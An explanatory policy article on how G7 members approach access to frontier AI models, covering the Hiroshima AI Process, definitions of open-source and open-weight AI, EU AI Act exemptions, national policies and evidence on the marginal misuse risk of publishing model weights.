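# Access to frontier AI models in G7 policy: openness, restriction and concentration

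## The G7 and the dispute over advanced AI models

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal group of wealthy democracies: the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada. The European Union also takes part. G7 governments have made joint commitments on artificial intelligence since their 2018 summit, but in 2026 they became divided over who gets to use the most capable AI models. A handful of companies, most of them American, build these models. The members disagree on whether developers should publish the models for anyone to download, keep them on their own computers, or share them with allied countries on agreed terms.

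### What the G7 can and cannot do

Six of the countries first met in 1975 at Rambouillet in France, after the first oil crisis. Canada joined a year later and the European Commission in 1977. The French foreign ministry, in *France's action in the G7* (2026), says the group has no legal existence, no permanent secretariat and, strictly speaking, no official members. Sources therefore differ on the EU's status. Malay Mail (2026) leaves it out of the seven and adds that it attends every summit but never takes the chair, while the French Treasury, in *France's G7 Presidency in 2026*, calls it a member. The difference matters little on most subjects, but it matters somewhat on AI because the EU has its own comprehensive AI law, which applies in France, Germany and Italy.

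The G7 presidency rotates each calendar year, from Italy in 2024 to Canada in 2025, France in 2026 and the United States in 2027. The presiding country hosts the leaders' summit, organises the ministerial and technical meetings, provides the resources and decides which outside countries to invite. The G7 has no secretariat to carry a subject over from one year to the next, so the agenda depends a good deal on the chair's priorities. France organised its year around seven ministerial tracks and almost 60 working groups, according to the French foreign ministry. The United States, whose companies lead in advanced AI, takes over the agenda in January 2027.

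G7 agreements are not legally binding. A commitment becomes a rule only when a member passes legislation or tells its regulators to act. The texts also differ in how much agreement they reflect. All the digital ministers endorsed the G7 (2026) ministerial declaration of 29 May. After their online meeting of 20 October, France issued a chair's statement, which the presiding country publishes in its own name. A chair's statement is good evidence of what the ministers discussed, but weaker evidence of what the other governments accepted.

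Governments seem to keep many of these promises. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026), a note for the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, puts members' compliance with their 2018 and 2025 summit commitments on AI and quantum technology at 74%, with the United States at 76%. For the 2025 summit's AI, quantum and digital commitments alone, it puts compliance at 91%, with the United States at 84%. These scores are respectable, but their significance depends on what governments promised. In the May declaration, ministers promised to "initiate discussions" on comparing AI risk assessments and to "continue discussions" on detecting AI-generated content. A government can fulfil such commitments by holding a meeting. The scores are weak evidence of how members would behave if a commitment required one of them to hand over, or give up, something valuable.

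### Where AI comes up

G7 leaders discuss AI at their yearly summit, where digital issues have long been growing in prominence. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) traces this rise from the L'Aquila summit of 2009 to the Kananaskis summit of 2025, where digital commitments made up 47% of the leaders' declarations. The share fell at Evian in June 2026, when wars and economic trouble crowded the agenda, though Bitter thinks the commitments there had more substance.

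The G7's digital and technology ministers, who do much of the detailed work, addressed both sides of the dispute in their May declaration. Under the heading of secure AI, they warned that malicious actors may misuse models for cyberattacks and for developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They also called AI openness a "cornerstone of technological leadership and innovation" and asked for clearer language to distinguish degrees of openness. They did not try to settle whether security or openness should take priority when the two conflict.

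Finance ministries and central banks have their own G7 track, which the French Treasury and the Banque de France ran in 2026. They focus on the banking system because a model that quickly finds flaws in software can find them in a payment network. The track includes the G7 Cyber Expert Group, a group of cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial supervisors. In a statement that Britain's HM Treasury (2025) published, the group encouraged governments to monitor AI and deal early with the cyber risks it may bring.

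*G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report on the October meeting, covers the channels that France listed in its chair's statement. Two more bodies have names that are easy to confuse. The Cybersecurity Working Group brings together the national cybersecurity agencies, and AI was one of its four subjects in 2026. The Ise-Shima Cyber Group belongs to the foreign ministries' track. Competition authorities hold their own meetings. The May declaration welcomed a Digital Competition Summit where they were to examine the inputs that AI companies need, such as computing power, data, energy and talent.

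Four or five offices in each government can therefore handle the same model, treating it as a product to promote, a risk to banks, a diplomatic problem or a possible monopoly. In October the ministers considered creating a dedicated high-level group to connect the tracks. France recorded the idea only as an option.

### Frontier models, weights and hosted access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The label is relative, so a model can lose it within months if a better one comes out.

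Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot on her phone to draft a letter to her landlord. The phone does almost none of the computing and sends her request to a data centre. There, the developer's computers turn the words into numbers and put them through a very long series of calculations using a fixed set of other numbers, often many billions. These calculations produce a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The computers pick one, add it to the text and repeat the process until the letter is finished.

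Those fixed numbers are the weights, and they hold nearly everything the model has learned. The developer set them during training by adjusting them repeatedly until the model predicted its training text well. Anyone with the weights and powerful enough hardware can run the model, or alter it by training it a little further on examples they choose.

The tenant has only hosted access, which means she uses the model over the internet while the developer keeps the weights. The developer can see her request, decline it, close her account or retire the model, and she has no say in any of this. If the developer had published the weights, her employer could download a copy and run it on its own machines. The developer could not recall that copy later, even if it or its government regretted the release.

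The United States has companies that clearly meet the definition of a frontier developer. The evidence that the other six members have one is much weaker. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, a Reuters report from June 2026, names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as developers of highly advanced models and describes American firms as dominant in cloud computing, chip design and the most advanced AI research. Bitter notes that the heads of leading AI companies from every G7 member sat with the leaders at Evian, but a country's leading AI company may be far from the frontier.

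The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the companies that signed an AI safety declaration in Paris in November 2026. The signatories give an idea of the field outside America. They include Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan, Black Forest Labs from Germany and Synthesia from Britain. Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose language models, so they are at least in the same business as the American leaders. Black Forest Labs is known for generating images and Synthesia for video. Britain is harder to classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters and does frontier work in London but belongs to an American company. China also has serious developers, but it is not in the G7, and agreements among the seven do not apply to what Chinese companies release.

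### The Hiroshima AI Process

The G7's main standing work on AI dates from Japan's presidency in 2023. At their summit in Hiroshima on 20 May that year, the leaders told the relevant ministers to set up a "Hiroshima AI process" to discuss generative AI before the end of the year. Its topics included copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. In December the G7 endorsed the results, including guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems.

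The code is voluntary. *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a handbook for companies from the Japanese communications ministry, sets out its 11 actions. Developers should identify and reduce risks throughout development, including before release. They should also watch for misuse after release, publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and protect their systems against intruders and disloyal insiders. Other actions concern labelling AI-generated content, technical standards, safety research and the protection of personal data. None of the 11 headings covers whether developers should publish their weights or which customers they should serve. In 2023 the G7 addressed how companies should behave once they had decided to build and release a system, and left the release decision to them.

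It is hard to tell who follows a voluntary code. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 gave the job of tracking this to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation based in Paris, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The result was a reporting framework, which has been open since 7 February 2025. Organisations fill in a questionnaire about their own practices, originally 39 questions in seven sections, and the OECD publishes the replies.

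Participation has grown from a low start. 春夏冬 counts 19 organisations in the first batch of April 2025, while the OECD counts 20. By 1 May 2026 the list had 25, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It also included a preparatory school in South Korea, but had no entry under Britain, France or Italy. *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, an article in the French trade publication Alliancy, called the result modest for a project backed by the largest G7 economies, which seems fair.

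The OECD (2026) then made the form easier to complete. Version 2.0, launched on 28 May, replaces many of the free-text answers with multiple choice and asks different questions of companies that develop models, build applications or only use them. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) counted 57 organisations, including Mistral and Cohere, that had promised to report under it. By 2 October, 31 had published their answers. The OECD has since added four more sets of answers, dated between 2 and 19 November.

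The French foreign ministry says the reporting mechanism certifies companies that apply the code successfully. The OECD, which runs the mechanism, states that recognition under it neither certifies compliance nor endorses anyone's practices, and its account is the more reliable one. The reports have some value because they present companies' claims about themselves in a format that allows comparison. A government that wants to know whether a particular model can hack into a bank will still have to test the model or rely on someone who has.

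The process has wider reach as a diplomatic effort. By August 2026, its "Friends Group" of supporters included 69 countries and the EU, and the October chair's statement again listed the reporting framework among the existing work the G7 could draw on. The process is the only G7 AI initiative to have survived several changes of presidency, but it was designed for a less contentious debate than the current one.

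### Three questions in one dispute

A European minister who complains about dependence on American AI could want at least three different things. She might want developers to publish their models' weights. She might accept that the weights stay secret but want a guarantee that hospitals and banks in her country can use the models. Or she might accept limits on use as well, but want a say in setting them. Much of the public argument shifts between these requests, though different evidence is relevant to each.

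A developer decides once per model whether to publish the weights, and cannot undo that decision. If it publishes them, the rest of the dispute largely no longer applies to that model. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but nobody can switch the model off.

If a developer keeps a model's weights private, someone has to decide who may use the model. Access can be open to anyone with a credit card or limited to a few dozen selected organisations, and it can depend on a customer's purpose, identity or nationality. A model with private weights can still be widely available, and most people who have used one did so through an ordinary consumer app.

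The dispute also concerns who decides the terms of access. A developer can set them itself, but its government can overrule it. Several governments could in principle agree on rules together, though the G7 has no power to enforce such an agreement. Two governments might both want a German hospital to have a given model and still disagree over whose permission it needs.

Keeping these apart helps avoid some bad inferences. Evidence that criminals could misuse published weights is a reason for caution about publishing, but it has very little bearing on whether the hospital should have hosted access supervised by the developer. A country that has lost hosted access has a grievance about who decides, but that doesn't mean publication would be safe. Diplomatic language tends to blur these distinctions. The signatories of the November declaration in Paris committed themselves to advanced AI that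 is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", a phrase that Mistral, which has published the weights of many of its models, and Anthropic, which keeps its own private, could both sign. Canada and France were the only G7 governments that had signed the declaration when the Prime Minister of Canada posted the text on 9 November.

In June 2026 the leaders had to confront the second and third questions. They had already learned how exposed their own networks were from Mythos, an Anthropic model able to find flaws in software. Kirton counts this as the first of two shocks. The second came on 12 June, three days before the Evian summit, when the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Bitter, Anthropic shut both models down worldwide without advance notice. Nobody had proposed publishing the weights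 of either model. Foreign customers lost hosted access because of a decision by a government they could not vote for, including any who wanted to use the models to find holes in their own defences before an attacker did. By the last day of the summit, the leaders were discussing a scheme that could restore access for "trusted partners", either countries or companies.

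## What "open" means, and how G7 members regulate open models

A developer that has trained a model can keep it inside the company, publish everything that went into making it, or choose something in between. People use the word "open" for much of that range. G7 ministers tried to clarify the terms in May 2026, and in Europe some legal duties now depend on which kind of openness a developer has chosen.

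### Degrees of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's own software send requests to a model. A bank, for example, can use one to build a model into its systems without holding the weights.

Staged release is more a schedule for releasing a model than a level of openness. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it studied possible harms with outside partners. By the end, anyone could download all four. Licences deserve more attention than they got in 2023, because two models that are equally easy to download can come with very different permissions. In the table below, fine-tuning means altering a model by further training.

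| Degree of release | Query | Fine-tune | Inspect | Run offline | Redistribute | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only | No | No | No | No | No | Monitor, patch and withdraw at will |
| Limited release | Selected organisations | If the developer offers it | Through answers only | No | No | Monitor, patch, withdraw, choose each customer |
| Public app | Yes | No | Through answers only | No | No | Monitor, patch, withdraw, close accounts |
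| Public API | Yes | Sometimes, on the developer's servers | Through answers, in bulk | No | No | Monitor, patch, withdraw, close accounts |
| Downloadable, restrictive licence | Yes | Within the licence | Weights | Yes | Within the licence | Publish a new version, sue over breaches |
| Downloadable, open licence | Yes | Yes | Weights | Yes | Yes | Publish a new version |
| Open source, with training code and data information | Yes | Yes, or retrain from scratch | Weights, code, data information | Yes | Yes | Publish a new version |

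The big step in opening a model is publishing its weights. Suppose a developer learns, a month after release, that a certain phrase gets users past the model's safeguards. If it hosts the model, it can block the phrase for everyone the same day, search its records for people who exploited it and close their accounts. If it has published the weights, it can release a corrected version and ask people to switch, but those who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old copy. Solaiman points out that users of a downloaded model can also remove controls such as content filters.

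In exchange, outsiders can study the model much more closely. Researchers who have the weights can examine them directly, repeat an experiment exactly and be sure that nobody has changed the model between two tests. Through an API, they can only query the model, although patient questioning can reveal more than one might expect. Solaiman describes how a testing tool from EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, let people work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models from API responses alone.

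As a compromise, developers have also let only approved people download the weights. Solaiman thought this unreliable because researchers share things with colleagues and the developer cannot track each copy. For example, Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and by early March the weights were circulating publicly. Even hosting doesn't guarantee control if copies exist elsewhere. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its first hosted release, while its developer was still planning the public release.

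Few households or small firms own the hardware to run a large model, even if they can download it, so many users of open-weight models rent them from a cloud company. The OECD's *AI Openness* (2025), a primer for policymakers, draws on a database of 51 such cloud providers in 11 countries. A firm that rents an open-weight model has hosted access, just like a customer of a closed one. But if one host refuses to serve the firm, another may be willing, and as a last resort the firm can buy the hardware.

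In the same database, about 55% of the generative models on sale in April 2025 had open weights. The OECD counted each distinct model that at least one company offered through an API, regardless of its users or revenue. The figure therefore shows that open-weight models were plentiful, but it doesn't measure their quality or popularity. The OECD found separately that their average benchmark scores had risen quickly since early 2024. The United States, China and France led in developing open-weight models.

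### Why "open source" fits AI badly

In software, "open source" has had a fairly settled meaning since 1998. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation, maintains ten criteria for licences. Under these criteria, anyone may read, change and pass on the source code, and a licence must not limit who uses the program or for what. Source code is the text that programmers write, and changing the program means editing that text.

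An AI model has no single counterpart to software's source code. The OECD explains that "source code" could mean the code that trains a model or the code that runs it, and a developer can publish either without the other. The weights are not source code, because they are produced by training and not written by a person. The Open Source Initiative's rule for software requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. When the initiative started work on AI, it was unclear what that form was for a model.

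The Open Source Initiative settled on a definition of open source AI in 2024, and InfoQ (2024) reported the approved text that November. Version 1.0 is based on four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make these freedoms real, a developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not have to release the data itself, but the description must cover all of it, including any data the developer cannot share. It must also list where to find the public data and where to obtain the data that third parties offer, sometimes for a fee.

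Critics can call this definition too strict or too lenient. People who adapt a model nearly always start from the finished weights, so the weights may seem good enough for making changes, and requiring training code and data information may seem excessive. The definition may also seem too lenient, because it requires only a description of the training data, not the data itself. Few organisations have the computing power to retrain a frontier model, so the promise that a skilled person could rebuild one is rather theoretical. The definition is easier to defend as a way to help outsiders study models, because if they don't know what a model was trained on, they will struggle to explain its behaviour or to tell whether it solved a test problem or the answer was in its training data.

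The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source software projects, has a rival definition. The OECD says this definition, unlike the Open Source Initiative's, involves sharing information about a model's components. That seems unfair, because the Open Source Initiative's full text sets out lengthy requirements for such information and also requires training code. The Linux Foundation's more useful contribution is its Model Openness Framework, which breaks a complete release into 17 components and sorts models into three classes. An "Open Model" comes with its architecture, weights and basic documentation under open licences. "Open Tooling" adds the code for training and testing, plus key datasets. "Open Science" also includes the raw training data, the log files and snapshots of the model taken during training.

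### The vocabulary the G7 adopted

On 29 May 2026 the digital ministers published the G7 (2026) Vision on AI openness, alongside their main declaration. The Vision calls for people to stop using "open" without qualification and to state which components they have released, and under what restrictions. This is partly meant to discourage "open washing", where a company takes credit for more openness than it offers. The ministers proposed four labels, all for models that are free of charge.

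"Open Source AI with Open Data" means releasing the weights, the code for running and training the model, and all the training data under an open-source licence. "Open Source AI" is the same, except that the developer may describe some of the data instead of supplying it if sharing it is legally or technically impossible. "Open Weights AI" requires only the weights and the code for running the model, also under an open-source licence. "Weights Available AI" includes the same components as "Open Weights AI", but the licence has restrictions, for instance on commercial use or on particular countries.

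Two of these labels differ from common usage. Most people, and the OECD, call any model with downloadable weights "open-weight", but in the G7's scheme a model with a restrictive licence does not qualify as "Open Weights AI". The G7 is also stricter about data than the Open Source Initiative (OSI). According to the OSI, the Vision broadly follows the OSI's definition but allows developers to withhold training data only when sharing it is impossible. A company that could publish its data but chooses not to might therefore meet the OSI's definition but not the G7's.

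Open Source Initiative staff helped draft the Vision over three months and took part in the negotiations, online and in Paris. This probably improved the definitions, since G7 officials had no comparable expertise available, but it also means that an advocate for open source helped write the governments' text. The economic case came from an OECD discussion paper on the benefits of openness. Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth* notes that the paper leaves the risks and downsides to future research. The Vision therefore can't establish whether openness is good on balance, and ministers did not claim that it could.

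The ministers accepted, however, that governments should weigh openness against possible military uses, security vulnerabilities and supply-chain risks. They also called for future work on the risks of AI that is "not fully open", including malicious use. The wording is odd because the usual worry about malicious use concerns weights that anyone can download, and those are available at all four of the G7's levels of openness. "Not fully open" could cover closed models, partly open ones or both.

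Digital Policy Alert, which tracks government measures on digital policy, lists all seven countries as implementers of the Vision. That term suggests more than the Vision requires, since the document describes itself as a non-binding reference and leaves existing laws untouched. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a February report comparing policy in the EU, the United States, Britain and China, had found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. The Vision does not supply one. It gives developers labels but no rule for which models should get which degree of release.

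### Hard cases

Meta called its Llama models open source for years, despite objections from the Open Source Initiative. Anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights, but a company with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission from Meta. For some later Llama models that handle images, the licence withheld rights from people and companies based in the EU. Under the G7's labels, these models are "Weights Available AI". A hospital's lawyers will read the licence and refuse to let staff break it, so a geographical restriction may effectively block the hospital from using the model, while a criminal will ignore the licence. Restrictive licences therefore remove some of the benefits of open weights while doing little to prevent misuse.

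A different problem arises when a developer publishes the weights under a generous licence but doesn't disclose the training data. Companies can adapt such a model and sell products based on it without asking permission, which is all the openness many businesses need. But nobody outside the developer can check whether the training data included pirated books, private medical records or the questions from a test the model later passed. The Open Source Initiative says explicitly that even to be called "open source weights", weights must come with the data information and code behind them. The G7's term "Open Weights AI" describes this kind of release better, mainly because it doesn't imply any openness about data.

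None of the definitions handles OpenAI's case well, because each label applies to a single model. In August 2025 OpenAI published two open-weight models called gpt-oss under a standard open-source licence, and two days later it launched GPT-5, whose weights it kept. gpt-oss qualifies as "Open Weights AI" whatever else the company withholds. An OECD blog post, *AI openness*, described gpt-oss as giving the public the parameters of a "frontier-level AI system", which was generous even at the time, since OpenAI was about to release GPT-5. A minister who hears that American companies publish open models may assume that these include their best ones, and it would be a mistake to base a national plan on that. She needs to know which model a company has opened and how far it trails the one that stayed closed.

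A developer can also do the reverse, publishing its code but withholding the weights. The OECD notes that an outsider with enough data and computing power could then train an equivalent model. Few outsiders have enough of either, so most are left without a model they can run.

### The EU's exemption and its limits

The EU has written a version of openness into its AI Act, which places duties on anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market. Uploading a model to a public repository counts as putting it on the market, even if the developer sells nothing. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model may qualify as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

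The duties are in the European Commission's *Article 53*. A developer must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model information about its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties at the top of that list, and foreign ones don't have to appoint a representative in the EU. All of them still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The European Commission explains in its guidelines on the Act that publishing a model already reveals much of what the documentation would contain, but not necessarily where the training data came from or whether the developer respected copyright.

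To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. In the Commission's reading, a licence fails if it permits only research, forbids redistribution or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Llama's licence has such a user threshold, set at 700 million. Developers may check users' identities for security reasons, provided they do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

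The developer also can't charge for the model, and the Commission interprets charging broadly. A model that is free for academics but not for businesses does not qualify. Neither does one that people can use only on the developer's website, if the site charges for access or shows paid advertisements. The developer can still sell optional support or a premium version alongside the free model.

None of these conditions requires the developer to publish training code or training data. A model can therefore be "free and open-source" under EU law while the G7 would call it only "Open Weights AI" and the Open Source Initiative would not call it open source. The Commission is also more permissive than both in allowing a licence to forbid specific uses that would seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the limits are proportionate and objective. All the labels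 below require the developer to release the weights.

| Label | Training code | Training data | Limits on use in the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Initiative: open source AI | Required | Detailed information required | Not allowed |
| G7: Open Source AI with Open Data | Required | All data required | Not allowed |
| G7: Open Source AI | Required | Required, or information where sharing is impossible | Not allowed |
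| G7: Open Weights AI | Not required | Not required | Not allowed |
| G7: Weights Available AI | Not required | Not required | Allowed |
| European Commission: exempt open-source model | Not required | Public summary only | Narrow safety limits allowed |

The exemption does not cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the ones that matter most in the G7 dispute. The AI Act uses this term for models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models, and the Commission can also designate models. Their developers must notify the Commission, test the model by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. They must also provide the usual documentation, whatever the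 model's licence.

Under Recital 104 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a model's transparency and open-source licence are not sufficient reason to exempt its developer if the model presents a systemic risk. The exemption lets publication replace paperwork because publishing a model gives outsiders information, but publishing does not make a dangerous model safer and may make it more dangerous.

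The EU does not ban developers from publishing such a model's weights, but it makes them responsible for risks that become much harder to manage after release. Developers therefore have to do most of their work to reduce these risks beforehand, and the law gives them a strong reason to withhold the weights if they can't reduce the risks enough.

Enforcement has the same weakness. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, test models, restrict their availability and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to recall a model. A recall is an effective remedy for a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it reaches little beyond the official download page.

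The Commission treats people who modify a released model as providers, with duties of their own, only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This protects a small firm that adapts an open model to handle insurance claims, which seems right. But fine-tuning away a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of the original computing power, so someone could make the model considerably more dangerous and stay far below the threshold. Because the test is only indicative, the Commission could still treat that person as a provider, though someone anonymous would be hard to find.

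Article 53, as it stood on 27 July after the EU's 2026 revision of the Act, still contains both the exemption and its exclusion of systemic-risk models. The enforcement record is very short. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report from October, describes the Commission reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, to questions it had sent in late August about safety and security. The Commission had not named the companies, and a request for information is not a finding that anyone broke the law. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a regulator must check a model's release date before deciding which duties apply.

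### American policy

The US government has supported open weights under two presidents, though for somewhat different reasons. In October 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department to study powerful models whose weights are widely available. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the department's agency for telecoms and internet policy, carried out the study and reported in July 2024. It concluded that the evidence did not justify either restricting the publication of weights or permanently ruling out restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, test models against warning signs and be ready to act if the risks grew. It framed these risks as marginal, meaning the harm a release adds to what people could already do with other tools.

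In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule covering the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, presumably because there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a stronger one. The rule had little practical effect because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, but it shows how a government can control closed weights without restricting open ones.

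President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more enthusiastic about open models. It argued that start-ups benefit from models they can use without depending on a closed provider, that companies and governments with sensitive data often can't send it to an outside developer, and that academic research relies on open weights. It also argued that open models have geopolitical value because they could become worldwide standards, which the administration wanted to be American and to reflect American values. The plan left the decision to publish with the developer, but promised a supportive environment, including better access to computing power for start-ups and academics. It also gave CAISI, the American government's model-testing body, the task of evaluating frontier models for national security risks of the kind the NTIA had worried about.

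The plan is executive policy, which an administration can change without Congress. It also applies most easily to models that companies are willing to give away. In June 2026, the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were hosted frontier models. An ally could reasonably conclude from the plan and these restrictions that the US government is willing to let foreigners have permanent access to American AI, as long as it isn't the most advanced.

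### The other G7 members

France has supported openness more than any other G7 member. It put the subject on the G7 agenda during its presidency, and its leading AI company, Mistral, built its reputation on open-weight models. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for the general-purpose models themselves and proposed codes of conduct instead. The Act included binding rules anyway, although its exemption for open-source models spared some developers from part of them.

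German and Italian policy on open models is harder to separate from the EU's. Italy passed its own AI law in September 2025, but the law states that it creates no obligations beyond those in the AI Act. An Italian company that wants to publish a model's weights therefore consults the Act and the Commission's guidelines, as a French or German company would.

Britain is outside the EU and has no general AI statute. In February 2024 the government said that open release had generally been good for innovation and transparency. It also noted growing agreement on the need to explore testing the most powerful models, including open ones, before release. Labour, which came to power that July, had promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. Such a law could greatly affect open-weight models if it required developers to keep control of a model after release, which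 is almost impossible once the weights are published.

Canada also relies on voluntary commitments. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session. Under a voluntary code from 2023, companies make more commitments if their advanced systems are available to the public, but none specifies whether they should publish weights.

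Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that mainly promotes research and use. The law has no fines for developers and no licensing system for models, so a Japanese company can publish weights without the government's approval. Japan's safety guidance comes largely from voluntary guidelines and the Hiroshima code, which doesn't address publishing weights either.

Diplomatic statements are limited evidence of where G7 members stand on open models. In February 2025 France, Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan signed a declaration at a summit in Paris that called for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical and safe, among other things. The United States and Britain did not sign, but that does not show that they opposed open models. Britain's stated objections concerned global governance and national security, and the American government published its plan in favour of open weights five months later.

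## Whether publishing model weights makes misuse more likely

Governments that weigh openness against security need to know roughly how much harm publishing a model's weights adds, compared with not publishing them. A model that explains how to break into a company's network adds little risk if a textbook or ten other models offer the same explanation.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm if a developer publishes the weights, minus the expected harm if it keeps them and people use the best tools available anyway:

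marginal risk = E(harm with the release) − E(harm with the best tools available anyway)

E stands for expected value, the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. Suppose criminals would do €100 million of damage to hospitals next year with the tools they already have, and €130 million with a newly published model. The marginal risk is €30 million, even if the criminals use the new model in every attack. If hospitals made better use of the model than the criminals did, and damage fell to €90 million, the marginal risk would be minus €10 million.

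Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, based a six-step method on this idea. An analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. She then asks what open models add to that risk, how easily society could adapt its defences, and which assumptions her answer depends on. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but none could show by itself that open weights had increased the risk.

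The method gives different answers for different harms. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues thought open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools for this and defenders could use the same ones. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because open image models run on an ordinary laptop, people had adapted them to depict particular victims, and the victims had no good defence.

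How much a published model adds to the risk of misuse depends largely on what it is compared with. It may add nothing if a closed model of equal ability would have answered the same request, but a great deal if the closed model would have refused. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the closed model is safe, since its safeguards can fail too.

They acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. Another problem is that risks can accumulate. If ten developers in turn each publish a model slightly better than the last, each can honestly report a small marginal risk while the total risk grows large.

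### The case against publication

The argument that publishing a frontier model's weights makes misuse more likely needs four premises:

1. The model adds dangerous capability.
2. Publication removes the developer's limits on use, and nobody can undo it.
3. Attackers gain more from the model than defenders do.
4. Attackers don't already have a close substitute.

Someone could accept all of this and still favour publication because they think the benefits are larger. If any premise fails badly, the argument loses most of its force. A premise can also be true for cyberattacks but false for biological weapons, so it makes little sense to argue about misuse in general.

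### Whether the models add dangerous capability

The best public evidence concerns hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

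In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, whose Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, was about to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of the test attack on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It concludes that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

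One objection is that tests overstate what models can do in practice. "The Last Ones" has no defenders watching the network and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately left a path for the attack. The gap between tests and reality may be even larger in biology, because answering questions about viruses is very different from growing one.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory but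 no protocols, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference well within chance. A larger share of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

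This null result is weaker evidence than it seems because so few people finished. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. At the lower actual rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they devised after seeing the results. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models, but the trial can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

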